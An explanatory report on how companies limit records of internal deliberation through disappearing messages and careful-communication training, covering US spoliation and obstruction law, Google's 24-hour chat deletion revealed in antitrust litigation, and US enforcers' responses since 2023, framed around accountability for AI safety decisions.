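# Disappearing messages and careful-communication rules: how companies limit records of internal deliberation, and what that means for AI safety accountability

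## How company messages are kept, deleted and obtained by courts

Companies do much of their deliberating in email, chat and comments on shared documents. In the United States, the other side in a lawsuit can obtain many of these records, which is partly why some companies limit what their staff write down and how long it is kept. One way is ephemeral messaging, in which software deletes messages after a set time, either by default or because users chose it. Another is privilege labeling, in which staff mark a message as privileged or copy in a lawyer, whether or not anyone is seeking legal advice. Companies also give careful-communication training, which teaches staff what to put in writing, with lawsuits and publicity in mind.

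These habits matter for artificial intelligence because much of what an outsider would want to know about a safety decision is how the company deliberated. If a company releases a model over an engineer's objection, the public usually does not learn of the objection. To reconstruct the decision later, a court, a regulator or the company's own board needs either a decision record (a document that shows who decided what, when, on what evidence and over which objections) or the messages in which people debated it. Whether those messages still exist depends on software settings and American procedural law.

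### How automatic deletion works

Messages on a company's internal chat system are normally stored on a server that the company or its vendor controls. An administrator sets how long messages are kept by default, such as a day, a year or indefinitely, for everyone or for particular teams. The system may also let users change the setting for individual conversations, within limits the administrator sets. A program on the server then deletes messages when their time is up, without anyone having to decide about each one. Google Chat's "history off" setting worked this way, deleting one-on-one messages after 24 hours.

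Private apps run the deletion timer on each person's device. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Ephemeral Messaging* (2021), published by a nonprofit legal research institute, includes a description of this feature from Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Users can set a timer for any conversation, and the setting applies to everyone in it. Each recipient's countdown starts when that person reads the message, so copies of the same message can disappear at different times. Confide, another app, erases a message after one reading. Porter Wright (2021), a law firm, adds that the sender can usually control how long a message stays visible and that many of these apps also try to block screenshots. Wickr, an encrypted messenger, combines features of private apps and company systems by letting a company's administrators set retention periods for different groups of users, much as they would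 for email.

Disappearing messages are often impossible to recover because no second copy exists. When someone deletes an ordinary email, the recipient usually still has it, but an ephemeral app erases the message at both ends. Some apps also erase the metadata, such as who sent a message and when, which makes it hard to prove even that a conversation took place. If the app uses end-to-end encryption, the company that carries the messages can't help much either, because only the participants' devices hold the keys needed to read them. Data can also be hard to extract from phones. In slides for a training day, The Sedona Conference (2025) warned that most data sources now use advanced encryption by default and that software updates sometimes outpace the tools specialists use to collect data. Messages on a company server are somewhat easier to recover because a backup may have been made before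 they were deleted, though companies overwrite backups too. Otherwise, investigators depend on someone having taken a screenshot, forwarded a copy or remembered what was said.

### Retention schedules, discovery and litigation holds

Large organizations commonly have a retention schedule, which sets how long they keep each kind of record before deleting it. Routine deletion under such a schedule is generally lawful, even for chats only a day old, until a duty to keep the records arises. Some duties apply even without a lawsuit. For example, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires brokers and dealers to retain their communications.

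Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In federal court, a party may obtain any nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. Lawyers normally search only the files of an agreed list of people, called custodians, and the two sides often fight over who is on it. They may therefore miss the most informative message if the engineer who has it is not on the list.

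"Nonprivileged" mainly means not covered by attorney-client privilege, the rule that protects certain confidential communications from disclosure. To be privileged, a communication must be between a client and a lawyer, or people acting for them, and be made in confidence to obtain or give legal advice. The client, which can be a company, must also not have given up the protection, for example by showing the message to outsiders. Privilege covers the communication but not the facts in it. A company may withhold an engineer's message asking its lawyer for advice about a failed safety test, but the engineer may still have to testify that the test failed. Parties often dispute whether copying in a lawyer satisfies these conditions. Privilege does not permit deletion either. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019) cites rulings that a party must preserve relevant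 material even if privilege would ultimately exempt it from discovery.

A litigation hold is a company's instruction to suspend deletion of records relevant to a case. (The Sedona Conference prefers "legal hold" because the same process is used for government investigations and tax audits.) The notice typically goes to the key custodians and to data stewards, the people who run the computer systems. The stewards are especially important when deletion is automatic, because even if a custodian complies fully with the notice, the server will keep deleting records until somebody changes the setting. The Sedona Conference therefore advises organizations to monitor compliance regularly. It also advises releasing the hold when the duty to preserve records ends, so that normal deletion can resume.

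A litigation hold need not cover everything. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a federal court in New York said that requiring a corporation facing litigation to keep every email and every backup tape "would cripple large corporations". The company therefore has to choose what to keep before it knows exactly what the other side will ask for.

### When the duty to preserve begins

The duty to preserve is the legal duty to keep relevant records once litigation is reasonably foreseeable. It certainly exists by the time a company receives the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, but it can begin well before that. The test is objective. A judge asks whether a reasonable party in the same circumstances would have foreseen litigation, so a company is not excused because its managers failed to consider it. According to The Sedona Conference, no checklist can determine when the duty begins.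 Relevant factors include how much the organization knew about the claim and how much risk the claim posed to it.

Two cases that the institute cites illustrate when a company has a duty to preserve records. In litigation over the music-sharing service Napster, a venture capital firm received a subpoena (a legal demand for documents) when it was not yet a party to the dispute. The court held that the subpoena alone did not give the firm reason to expect a suit against itself, but that the duty arose one month later, when there were clear signs that the recording industry would sue Napster's investors. The complaint against the firm came almost three years after that. In a 2018 case about the drug Abilify, the court rejected the plaintiffs' argument that events across the industry should have put the manufacturer on notice. By the same reasoning, general talk of lawsuits against AI developers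 would probably not oblige a particular developer to start saving its chats, though a specific injury, complaint or threat might.

Whether a company breaks the law by letting a message be deleted can depend on when it should have expected a lawsuit. In a hypothetical case, an AI company's chat system erases messages after 24 hours. An engineer writes to her manager that the safety filter in a product already on sale is failing and that the company should withdraw the product. On March 10, the company receives a letter from a lawyer threatening to sue on behalf of a client harmed by the product. Nothing earlier would have led a reasonable company to expect a suit, and no other law required it to keep the message. If the server deleted the message on March 9, the company broke no duty, even though the message may have been the best evidence there would ever be. The company should have prevented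 a deletion on March 11, and a court can ask why it did not. If the client had sent an angry complaint about a serious injury in February, a judge could well decide that the duty began then, which would make the March 9 deletion a problem too.

### The tests in Rule 37(e)

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that should have been preserved. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), in the form that took effect on December 1, 2015, governs the spoliation of electronic information in federal civil cases. The duty to preserve evidence comes from the common law, which judges developed through their decisions, rather than from the rule. Grimm (2015), the judge who chaired the rulemakers' discovery subcommittee, explained that the rule leaves this duty in place. The rule governs the consequences of a breach, which a judge determines by working through a series of questions.

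A judge first asks whether the company should have kept the information for this litigation. The rule does not apply if the information was lost before that duty began, so it does not cover the March 9 deletion. The advisory committee that drafted the rule cautioned in its notes (reproduced in full in the e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*) that breaking a separate retention requirement, such as a regulation or the company's own policy, does not by itself prove that the company had a duty to its opponent in a particular lawsuit.

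The court must next decide whether the company took reasonable steps to preserve the data. The committee did not demand perfection, and a company that took sensible precautions is safe under the rule even if a flood, a failed cloud service or a malicious attack destroys the data. Judges may consider cost and the party's experience with litigation, which should leave a large technology company with less room for excuses than an individual. The 2006 version of the rule barred sanctions under the federal rules, absent exceptional circumstances, for data lost through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system, including automatic deletion. Even then, the committee wrote that a party could not let a routine keep running in order to destroy specific information it had to preserve. Since 2015, routine operation has been only one factor in judging reasonableness, and the prospect of litigation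 may require a company to interrupt it.

If the steps were inadequate, the judge asks whether other discovery can restore or replace the lost information. Suppose the manager had pasted the engineer's warning into an email, and the email survives. The opponent gets the email, and the rule then allows no sanctions. The judge can order further searches for such substitutes and decide who pays for them, in proportion to how much the lost information matters. The Sedona Conference notes that some authorities disagree and would still allow sanctions against a party that tried to destroy evidence but failed because a copy turned up. It has endorsed that view elsewhere.

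If the message cannot be replaced, the remedies depend on prejudice and intent. Prejudice means harm to the other side's ability to make its case. It is hard to prove because nobody can read the missing message to judge its importance, and the committee deliberately let judges decide which side has the burden of proof. A judge who finds prejudice may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure it. In the example, the judge might stop the company from showing the jury a memo that praises the filter, because the lost message could have contradicted it. The judge might also let both sides tell the jury about the deletion and let the jury weigh it with the other evidence. Barring the company from offering any evidence for its central defense would normally go too far.

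A judge may impose the severe remedies only after finding "intent to deprive," meaning that the party that lost the data meant to keep its opponent from using it in the case. The judge may then presume that the lost information was unfavorable to that party, or instruct the jury that it may or must presume so, which lawyers call an adverse inference. The judge may also dismiss the case if the plaintiff destroyed the evidence, or enter a default judgment if the defendant did, in which case the defendant loses without a trial on the merits. The judge does not have to impose any of these remedies even when intent is clear, and the committee advised against them where the lost information was unimportant or a lesser measure would be enough.

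Courts have long drawn adverse inferences from missing evidence. In *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep took a jewel he had found to a jeweler, who did not return it, and the court allowed the inference that the stone was of the best quality. The committee behind the current federal rule reasoned that someone who destroys evidence to keep it out of court probably expected it to hurt their case. Carelessness doesn't support that conclusion, because a careless company may just as easily have lost a message that would have helped it. Before 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference for negligence alone, but the current rule forbids this for electronic information, even when the negligence was gross.

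Much therefore depends on how a court decides what a company intended. Allman (2024) writes in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement* that the crucial element is the reason for the destruction, not just whether it was deliberate. Direct proof of intent is rare, so courts look at the timing and method of deletion, why some evidence survived and some did not, the company's preservation policies, and whether it has a credible explanation. Allman is a former general counsel who sat on the panel that pressed for the 2015 rule, and he plainly approves of the strict standard. He also thinks that even the severe remedies require some showing of prejudice, since the loss of irrelevant data harms nobody. According to the committee's note, however, the rule requires no separate finding of prejudice once a court finds intent, because the intent itself supports the inference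 that the loss did harm.

All this applies to electronic information in federal civil cases. State courts apply their own law, and federal courts still use older case law for paper documents.

### Criminal obstruction

Rule 37(e) applies in civil lawsuits, but destroying records can also be a federal crime under section 1519 of Title 18 of the United States Code, which Congress added in 2002. The official text in GovInfo's *Title 18* defines the offense as knowingly altering, destroying, concealing or falsifying a record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation or the proper administration of a matter within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency, or a bankruptcy case. Individual employees can be charged, and the maximum prison sentence is 20 years. A prosecutor must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt.

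The wording also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter, so the section can apply before an investigation begins, and its timing differs from the civil rule's. In the example, the ordinary purge of March 9 is not a crime, because nobody intended to obstruct anything. But if the manager had deleted the warning by hand that day because she expected a federal agency to investigate, she could face prosecution under section 1519, even though no one had yet threatened to sue the company. On its face, the section does not cover a private claim for damages that involves no federal agency or bankruptcy case.

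## What Google did: chats deleted after 24 hours and training to "Communicate with Care"

Google's internal chat is the best-documented example of automatic deletion at a technology company, because three antitrust lawsuits revealed the details. Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, sued in August 2020 over Google's app store for Android phones. The Justice Department sued in October 2020 over internet search, and again in January 2023 over "ad tech," the software that buys and sells advertising space on websites. Judge James Donato, who presided over Epic's case, heard testimony about the chats in January 2023 and issued written findings on March 28. Many further details come from the Justice Department's filings, which quote Google's own internal documents but select examples that support the department's case against Google.

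### The 2008 memo

On September 16, 2008, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, and an engineering executive, Bill Coughran, emailed the company's staff about how to write at work. Their memo is quoted beneath an employee's reply in a trial exhibit, Drake's *Business communications in a complicated world* (2008). Walker and Coughran said that Google faced a government review of a deal with Yahoo and lawsuits over copyright, patents and trademarks, and that they expected more such challenges. Because an opponent could obtain anything staff wrote and take it out of context, they asked everyone to avoid sarcasm, speculation and legal conclusions, and to "think twice" before writing about "hot topics."

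They also announced that chats would now be "off the record" by default, the older name for history off, to "help avoid inadvertent retention of instant messages." Google had previously saved chats by default, according to the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), which cite testimony by Sundar Pichai, now Google's chief executive. Staff could still save conversations they found useful, and Walker and Coughran told anyone under a litigation hold who had to chat about the case to do so on the record. So from the start, the software deleted messages by default, and individual employees were responsible for preventing that. Donato examined essentially the same arrangement more than 14 years later.

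Matthew Drake, the employee whose reply became the exhibit, objected the same day. He wrote that he used chat interchangeably with email and went back to old chats for links, instructions and "decisions we made." He asked whether he could save his own chats by default, since ticking a box for every conversation would waste a lot of his time. Other employees later complained that they had lost important conversations because of the default, according to the Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of the United States' Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023).

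### How long a message lasted

How long Google kept a message depended on where an employee sent it and whether chat history was on. One-on-one chats lasted 24 hours with history off, which was the default, and 30 days with history on. Group chats with history on lasted 18 months, as did messages in "threaded rooms," which were named chat rooms where users could not turn history off. Google also normally kept email for 18 months, which its email policy counted as 540 days. When an employee was under a litigation hold, Google automatically preserved that person's email and any chats with history on, but not chats with history off.

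Suppose that at noon on August 14, 2020, a Google employee wrote to a colleague, "Developers have no real alternative to our store." Epic had sued the day before, so Google already had a duty to preserve the message. The table gives the date each channel would have deleted it.

| Channel | Sender under no hold | Sender under a hold |
|---|---|---|
| One-on-one chat, history off | August 15, 2020 | August 15, 2020 |
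| One-on-one chat, history on | September 13, 2020 | Kept until the hold ends |
| Group chat, history off | August 15, 2020 | August 15, 2020 |
| Group chat with history on, or threaded room | February 5, 2022 | Kept until the hold ends |
| Email | February 5, 2022 | Kept until the hold ends |

Turning history on later would not have saved the sentence, because the setting applied only to messages sent after the change. If the colleague had turned history on that afternoon before replying, Google would have kept the reply but still deleted the original message.

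The group-chat dates in the table are correct only if the 18-month period already applied in August 2020. Google had no separate written policy on chat until November 2020, a few weeks after the Justice Department filed the search case. An earlier policy, from 2015, covered both email and chat and set a 30-day retention period for chats with history on. According to the Justice Department, neither that policy nor Google's general one mentioned that the company deleted other chats after 24 hours.

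### What the training taught

Google trained employees in what to write and where to write it, in a program called "Communicate with Care." Some of Google's guidance was ordinary caution. *Five Rules of Thumb*, an internal ethics page printed out in January 2021, told employees to assume that every document they created, including emails and chats, could become public. It added that Google was "pretty good at finding things," even after someone had deleted them.

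In a 2011 memo, Google also advised its search team to avoid metaphors from war or sports and terms such as "market share," according to a 2024 *New York Times* investigation by David Streitfeld, republished by San Jose Inside as *How Google Spent 15 Years Creating a Culture of Concealment*. A later tutorial for new employees discouraged even "putting products in the hands of new customers," because a reader might take it as a plan to deny consumers a choice. Messages written this way still exist but are less informative. An investigator who searches for "market share" will find less if Google's staff have learned not to use the term.

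One training exercise asked how a fictional employee named Echo should raise a problem with a team lead. Echo and the trainee are working at 11 p.m. on a new product, the gStroller, when part of it crashes for the 14th time. Echo drafts an email to their team lead with the heading "This Thing Will Never Work." The trainee must decide whether Echo should send it now, send it in the morning, talk to the team lead in the morning, or chat "off the record" instead.

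Google called the last option "better than sending the email, but not without risk." Google did not keep such chats the way it kept emails, but anyone in the conversation could copy and paste them. Google added that the team lead might do so to discuss Echo's late-night message with Echo and the human resources department.

The exercise is partly about manners, and many managers would tell Echo to wait a day before sending the email. But the draft also reports that the Rockabye unit failed 14 times in one night of testing. If Echo moved the message to an off-the-record chat, Google would delete the test result along with the angry language, and by the next day there would be no record unless someone had copied it. An email would help anyone who later tried to find out who knew that the unit was failing, and when.

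In another slide, Google told employees that the training was not about "hiding stuff." The *Five Rules* page partly supports this, because it warns employees that Google could find deleted documents, and a company that wanted them to rely on deletion would be unlikely to say so. Google's claim is harder to reconcile with the comment on Echo's chat, because the only stated advantage of the chat is that Google does not keep it. The Justice Department also quotes an internal document whose author advised colleagues to discuss anything with "legal ramifications, such as privacy," in person, which leaves no record unless someone takes notes, and to put it in writing only after consulting the lawyers.

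### How the litigation hold worked

Donato found that Google sent its hold notice in the Epic case to about 360 employees, about 40 of whom were custodians. Each employee had to recognize when a chat touched on the lawsuit and then turn history on. Google told employees in an internal Q&A that it expected them to do this when a relevant topic came up. By then, somebody had usually already sent the message that raised the topic, and turning history on did not preserve that message.

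Genaro Lopez, who led Google's work on information governance, testified at the January 2023 hearing that the company could have turned history on by default for every employee under a hold. Google chose not to, and it told the court that it had not done so in any lawsuit of the previous five years. Nobody audited the chats to check whether employees were losing relevant messages. When Epic's lawyer asked Walker whether he had expected hundreds or thousands of employees to check every message against a list of topics, he replied that the policy had been "reasonable at the time."

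The instructions in the search case were stricter. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of a June 2023 ruling, Google told the court that its notices directed custodians not to discuss topics under the hold on messaging apps, including Google Chat, and to preserve the messages if they did. If everyone had complied, the 24-hour deletion would have destroyed little that mattered to the case. But Google relied on its employees to comply in this case too.

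The Justice Department took years to notice the gap. In November 2019, Google wrote to the department that it had put a hold in place and that "the legal hold suspends auto-deletion." In early 2022, the department complained that Google had produced only several hundred chats, although its employees used chat regularly. Google answered that it had followed the agreed review process. Google did not acknowledge to the department in the search case until January 11, 2023, that a hold did not automatically preserve chats with history off.

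Google argued that the department should have known earlier, partly from what Google had told the government in another investigation and from letters it had sent to investigators in Texas. The Justice Department's *The United States' Reply in Support of Its Motion for Sanctions* (2023) concedes that Google had disclosed parts of its chat policy in the other investigation, but denies that it had explained the important parts, that history was off by default and that Google deleted history-off chats every 24 hours. Whichever side is right, experienced antitrust lawyers with the power to demand documents took more than three years to realize that a whole category of them was disappearing.

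### What employees did

Jamie Rosenberg, a former vice president, and Jim Kolotouros, a vice president who managed Android partnerships, both testified that they had kept chat history off throughout their time at Google. The plaintiffs in the Epic case raised concerns about chat deletion with the court in December 2021, based partly on testimony from another employee, Tian Lim, and chats Google produced from his files.

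In February 2023, the court ordered Google to search its saved chats and the deleted chats that remained temporarily in backup files. The search terms included "off the record" and "history off." Google produced 52,271 chats that month, and in March it gave nearly 20,000 chats from this material to the Justice Department.

These chats undercut Google's argument that people rarely discussed anything substantive with history off. A strategy executive for Android, who knew she was under several holds, wrote that she discussed revenue-sharing agreements "all day" with history off. Those agreements were the contracts at the center of the search case. Another employee described turning history off "so that we can speak (more) freely." Pichai asked colleagues in a group chat to turn history off. *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* (Edelman, 2025) recounts that he later testified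 he "was aware" that Google deleted such chats after 24 hours even when a hold required it to keep them.

The plaintiffs in the ad tech case filed a longer list of examples, and 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* reproduces some of them. One employee asked whether their chats were "privileged/discoverable," and a colleague replied that they should turn history off. In another chat, an employee wanted to leave history on because they needed "some info for memory purposes." Like Drake in 2008, they wanted a record for their work. A vice president refused, explaining that the discussion touched on legal and possibly competitive matters and that saved chats were discoverable.

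*Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* (Edelman, 2025), a collection of the filings compiled by a critic of the company, contains more examples. In January 2020, an employee who was under a hold proposed discussing ad targeting in a chat "with history off and without Nitish," a colleague. The plaintiffs said she wanted to leave him out because he was also under a hold. Another employee suggested turning history off but promised to "note it down somewhere" if anything important came up. Such a note would have recorded only what one participant thought worth keeping.

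It is hard to judge from such examples how common the behavior was. A request to turn history off usually survives because history was on when someone made it, and many of the excerpts end right after it. Conversations that began with history off, as one-on-one chats did by default, left nothing to quote. The examples show that some employees, including very senior ones, knew what the setting did and used it to avoid discovery, but not how many of the deleted chats mattered or how many employees never changed the setting.

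The best evidence of how much Google lost is the sharp rise in the number of chats it produced once the deletion stopped, which the ad tech plaintiffs showed in a chart they filed. For at least two trial witnesses, the volume of substantive chats increased eightfold. The plaintiffs selected those two, and the increase does not prove that the deleted chats contained anything damaging. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* reports that Google argued in that case that its emails, contracts and strategy documents already covered the same subjects.

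### The change in February 2023

On February 7, 2023, shortly before the Justice Department filed its motion for sanctions in the search case, Google agreed to stop deleting the chats by the end of the next day. The date then slipped to February 9. Google's lawyer described the employees' chats as "permanently set to history on," but the change applied only to employees under a litigation hold, who could no longer turn history off. The search case alone had 129 custodians.

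In a Google group chat (2023) that became an exhibit in the ad tech case, several employees noticed on February 9 that chat history was on and that they could not turn it off. One complained that he could no longer joke about "non work topics," and another offered to talk about such things on Signal or a personal email account. They worked out that a new litigation hold was responsible, swapped phone numbers, and set up a WhatsApp group.

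San Jose Inside describes this as a group formed "to secretly communicate," which may be too harsh, since the employees were also arranging to meet for a drink and the offer to use Signal was for conversations outside work. But in the same chat, they had criticized an AI presentation Google had given in Paris the day before and discussed which executives wanted control of its AI efforts and of Bard, its chatbot at the time. One wrote that a team's models "don't perform." Under the old default, Google would have deleted those remarks within a day. If the group later continued that discussion on WhatsApp, Google's new setting did not preserve it.

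By November 2024, according to Streitfeld's investigation, Google had extended the change beyond employees under a hold and made saving the default for everything, including chats. Employees under a hold still could not turn history off. Streitfeld does not report how long Google now keeps saved chats. If the old schedule still applies, a one-on-one chat between employees who are not under a hold disappears after 30 days.

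## The case for making companies keep their messages: US enforcers since 2023

Since 2023, US officials have tried to stop companies under investigation from losing evidence the way Google did. Most of these officials work at the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement. They have told prosecutors how to judge a company's handling of its messages and have rewritten the standard letters they use to demand documents.

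### Why enforcers want the chats

The enforcers' case starts with the fact that companies now do much of their business in chat. In a January 2024 blog post, the FTC wrote that programs such as Slack, Microsoft Teams, Signal and Google Chat had replaced paper and email at many companies, and that messages on them were company documents like any others. An investigator who reads only email may miss part of the discussion. Even law firms that defend companies accept this. McDermott's *FTC and DOJ* (2024), an alert for clients, warns that staff may write things in chat that appear nowhere in their email. An investigator can learn what a company decided from a final memo, but may need the chats to learn who objected and what answer they got.

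Companies also choose whether to use apps that erase messages by default. McDermott advises clients to approve only platforms on which administrators, rather than employees, control how long messages last. On this view, a lost message results from the company's choice of software and settings, and the company could have prevented the loss more easily than anyone else.

The enforcers' best argument is that when software erases everything employees don't actively save, the people under investigation decide what the investigator will see. Even honest employees can lose evidence this way, because they may not notice that a message is relevant. Afterward, the investigator can't tell what the message said or whether the employee meant to lose it. That uncertainty usually helps the company, since a court can't impose the severe remedies in Rule 37(e) without finding intent.

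This argument is hard to rebut once a company knows it is under investigation. It is weaker for the long periods when nobody has requested records and the law generally allows routine deletion, but the Justice Department's first move also covered those periods.

### March 2023: the questions prosecutors ask

When federal prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, and on what terms to settle, they consider its compliance program, meaning the policies, training and checks meant to prevent and detect lawbreaking. In September 2022, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco told prosecutors to consider whether the company had effective policies for preserving business messages on personal devices and outside apps. The law firm Vinson & Elkins points out in *Updated DOJ Guidance on Devices and Ephemeral Messaging* that a company's failure to ban disappearing messages would not by itself determine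 the prosecutors' decision. The firm also complains that the department had not explained how prosecutors should evaluate a company's efforts.

The Department of Justice's Criminal Division revised its guidance to prosecutors in March 2023. The *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2023) lists many questions for prosecutors to ask about messaging, including which apps staff use for business, which deletion settings each employee can choose, and why the company allows those settings. For personal phones, prosecutors ask whether the company may review business messages, whether it saves the data when someone replaces a device, and whether employees who are supposed to copy messages into the company's own systems actually do. They also ask whether the company has ever disciplined anyone for refusing access to messages, and whether disappearing messages have hampered its internal investigations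 or its answers to regulators.

Many of these questions concern what a company does in practice, so a written policy alone would not answer them. A prosecutor following this list would look for gaps such as Google's failure to audit its employees' chats during the Epic case.

The guidance does not order companies to keep anything, but they have a reason to follow it. The Justice Department said a company's record on preservation "may well affect the offer it receives to resolve criminal liability," in a passage quoted in *DOJ Releases Guidance on Corporate Practices Concerning Employees’ Use of Personal Devices* (Cohen, Peerce and colleagues, 2023). Kenneth Polite, then head of the Criminal Division, said that if a company failed to produce messages from outside apps, prosecutors would not "accept that at face value," according to O’Melveny's *Messages Disappear, Obligations Don’t* (2024).

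Prosecutors assess a company's compliance program as it stood at the time of the offense and as it stands when they decide on charges, so they can ask about deletions that broke no duty to preserve. In the earlier example, Rule 37(e) did not cover the March 9 deletion of the engineer's warning. But if the AI company later faced a criminal investigation over the product, prosecutors could ask why it had set its chat system to erase everything within 24 hours, and they could offer it a worse settlement if its answer was poor. They have this leverage only when they suspect a crime, and a company can make a bad safety decision without committing one.

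A company can also have a good explanation for its messaging policy. The department says messaging policies should fit a company's risks and business needs, and that business messages should be open to preservation "as appropriate and to the greatest extent possible." Nicole Argentieri, another senior official in the Criminal Division, acknowledged in December 2022 that staff may have legitimate reasons to use such apps, including the security of end-to-end encryption. If a company cites foreign law as the reason for its policy, prosecutors should ask it to explain the legal basis and how it kept its compliance program effective anyway.

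### January 2024: new wording in the letters

By the end of March 2023, the Justice Department and the FTC had also set up a working group on the wording of their demands for documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Officials worried that they were losing messages sent on encrypted platforms such as WhatsApp. On January 26, 2024, the FTC and the department's Antitrust Division announced they were changing their standard language to name collaboration tools and ephemeral messaging.

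The change applies to several kinds of document. Agencies use preservation letters to tell a company to keep its records, voluntary access letters to ask it to hand some over, and subpoenas or other compulsory process to require it to do so. Prosecutors use grand jury subpoenas in criminal investigations. A second request is a long demand for documents and data that either agency sends when it wants to examine a proposed merger closely.

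The FTC published its new model second request first, and Mayer Brown's *New FTC and DOJ Antitrust Division Document Preservation Guidance* (2024) compares it with the old one. The old model already covered "instant messages" and required companies to hand over their retention policies. The new one defines a messaging application as any electronic method the company and its employees have ever used to communicate for business, and it covers employees' own phones if they used them for work. A company must also supply a diagram of where it stores information, including backups, and list every messaging or collaboration app available on each custodian's devices during the period under review. Its retention policies must now cover chats specifically.

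Manish Kumar, a senior official in the Antitrust Division, said the new wording would ensure that neither companies nor their lawyers could "feign ignorance" about ephemeral messages, and that failure to produce such messages "may result in obstruction of justice charges." The FTC said it could ask a court for spoliation sanctions or refer a case to criminal prosecutors. Leslie Wulff, who ran the Antitrust Division's San Francisco office, warned that "missteps" in a cartel investigation could expose a company's lawyers, as well as its employees, to criminal liability.

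Kumar's warning goes further than section 1519, which does not cover a company that carelessly loses chats. Kumar also described the apps as "designed to hide evidence," which is hard to reconcile with Argentieri's remark 13 months earlier about their legitimate uses.

### Did the agencies create a new duty?

Lawyers for companies replied that the agencies had mostly repeated existing law. Nelson Mullins, a law firm, wrote that the update "does not fundamentally change the legal framework." The agencies also called the obligations longstanding, and the FTC said in its blog post that it was spelling out "what has always been the case."

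The history supports them. In an earlier post, the FTC had told companies that a demand for "all documents" covered Slack, Teams and WhatsApp messages as well as comments on shared documents. *Antitrust* (2020), a DealLawyers.com blog item, discussed that post on November 9, 2020, more than three years before the joint statement.

The law firm Covington (2024) drew a different conclusion. It argued that if the agencies felt they had to rewrite their letters, companies had been uncertain about how the old duties applied to new tools. It also stressed that courts, rather than agencies, decide what a company must keep. Because only the Antitrust Division signed for the Justice Department, it was unclear whether other parts of the department would take the same position.

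Covington is right about the courts, but its argument about uncertainty is weaker for any company that had read the FTC's earlier post. Even if the new wording created no duty to preserve, a company that has received a letter naming Signal will find it hard to claim later that it did not think Signal counted. That matters because the severe penalties depend on intent. McDermott expects the language to make sanctions easier to seek.

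The new disclosures may matter more. In the search case, the Justice Department took more than three years to learn that Google's hold did not automatically preserve history-off chats. A list of each custodian's apps and the retention policy for chats would probably have revealed this much sooner. The model demand that requires these items is for mergers, though, and the search case did not involve a merger. Mayer Brown expected the agencies to make similar changes to their other demands.

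### What a company does when a letter arrives

Once a letter has arrived, the agencies' statements and the law firms' advice amount to roughly this procedure:

1. The company finds out where its people actually discuss business. It has to ask them, because the IT department may not know about a WhatsApp group on employees' own phones.
2. Administrators turn off automatic deletion at once for everyone the letter affects. If the platform has a legal-hold function, McDermott advises using it, since it lets the company preserve a person's chats centrally. If a tool can't keep messages, the FTC says that the company may have to stop using it.
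3. The company sends a litigation hold to the relevant employees. Where each person controls the timer, as on Signal, O’Melveny recommends following up with them individually and considering an audit.
4. If the letter is a second request, the company prepares the storage diagram, the list of apps for each custodian and its retention policies.
5. The company searches the messages and hands over those that are relevant and not privileged. It may not drop a category on its own initiative. If searching some app would be too burdensome or is very unlikely to turn up anything, the company must explain this to FTC staff and ask them to narrow the request. Otherwise the staff may reject its certification that it has complied, which delays the merger.
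6. Before the company's lawyers tell the agency that no messages of some kind exist, they investigate whether that is true. The FTC encourages them to share a data map, which shows what kinds of information the company holds and where.

At an AI developer, this procedure could preserve more than the agency asked for. Suppose the FTC is examining the developer's purchase of a rival. It would want chats about prices and competitors, and an engineer's warning about a failing safety filter might well be irrelevant. But if administrators switch off deletion for the engineer's whole account, they save the warning too. It would then still exist if a court or the company's board wanted it later, unless the company had lifted the hold and resumed deletion. If the engineer was not under the hold, her messages would survive only if a colleague under the hold had received them.

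### November 2024: training on "hot" words

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division updated its 2019 compliance guidance on November 12, 2024, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs in Criminal Antitrust Investigations* (2024), the new version, adopts much of the Criminal Division's list on messaging. It tells prosecutors to ask whether a company has clear rules on when employees may use ephemeral messaging and when they must preserve the messages. Prosecutors should also ask what the company teaches employees about destroying documents and obstructing justice.

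Prosecutors should also ask whether a company that trains staff on antitrust "hot" words aims to detect and deter violations, "as opposed to making violations harder to detect." Such training may prevent a crime, or at least get someone to call a lawyer, if it teaches salespeople that an email about "agreeing prices" with a competitor is a warning sign. It helps to hide a crime if it teaches them to describe the same conversation in blander words. Google's advice to its search team to avoid the term "market share" would raise this question, although a company could answer that staff often use legal terms loosely and that opponents exploit this.

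The guidance is mainly for criminal cases such as price fixing, but the Antitrust Division says its civil teams will consider many of the same factors when a company seeks credit for its compliance efforts. It also says the document has no force of law. The factors are not a checklist, and a small company can expect prosecutors to take its size into account.

### Fines for off-channel messages

Broker-dealers face stricter rules, because the Securities and Exchange Commission requires them to keep their business communications whether or not anyone is investigating. Messages are "off-channel" when staff conduct business on an app the firm does not record, such as WhatsApp on a personal phone. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that penalties over unapproved technology cost Morgan Stanley $200 million.

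Under a standing duty of this kind, the regulator only needs to show that the firm failed to keep communications covered by the rule. It does not have to prove when the firm should have foreseen a lawsuit or whether the missing messages would have hurt the firm, which is much of what makes spoliation hard to prove. However, the rule applies to brokers and dealers, and only a law aimed at AI developers' safety discussions could oblige them to keep those records.

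### The FTC's complaint about Amazon and Signal

The FTC is suing Amazon on antitrust grounds, partly over its treatment of the merchants who sell on its site. The agency says it told Amazon in 2019 that it was investigating and that the company should preserve its documents. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s Bezos, Jassy Deleted Chats Despite FTC Antitrust Probe* (2024) reports the allegation that executives used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, between April 2019 and May 2022. They allegedly included founder Jeff Bezos, his successor as chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the company's top lawyer, David Zapolsky.

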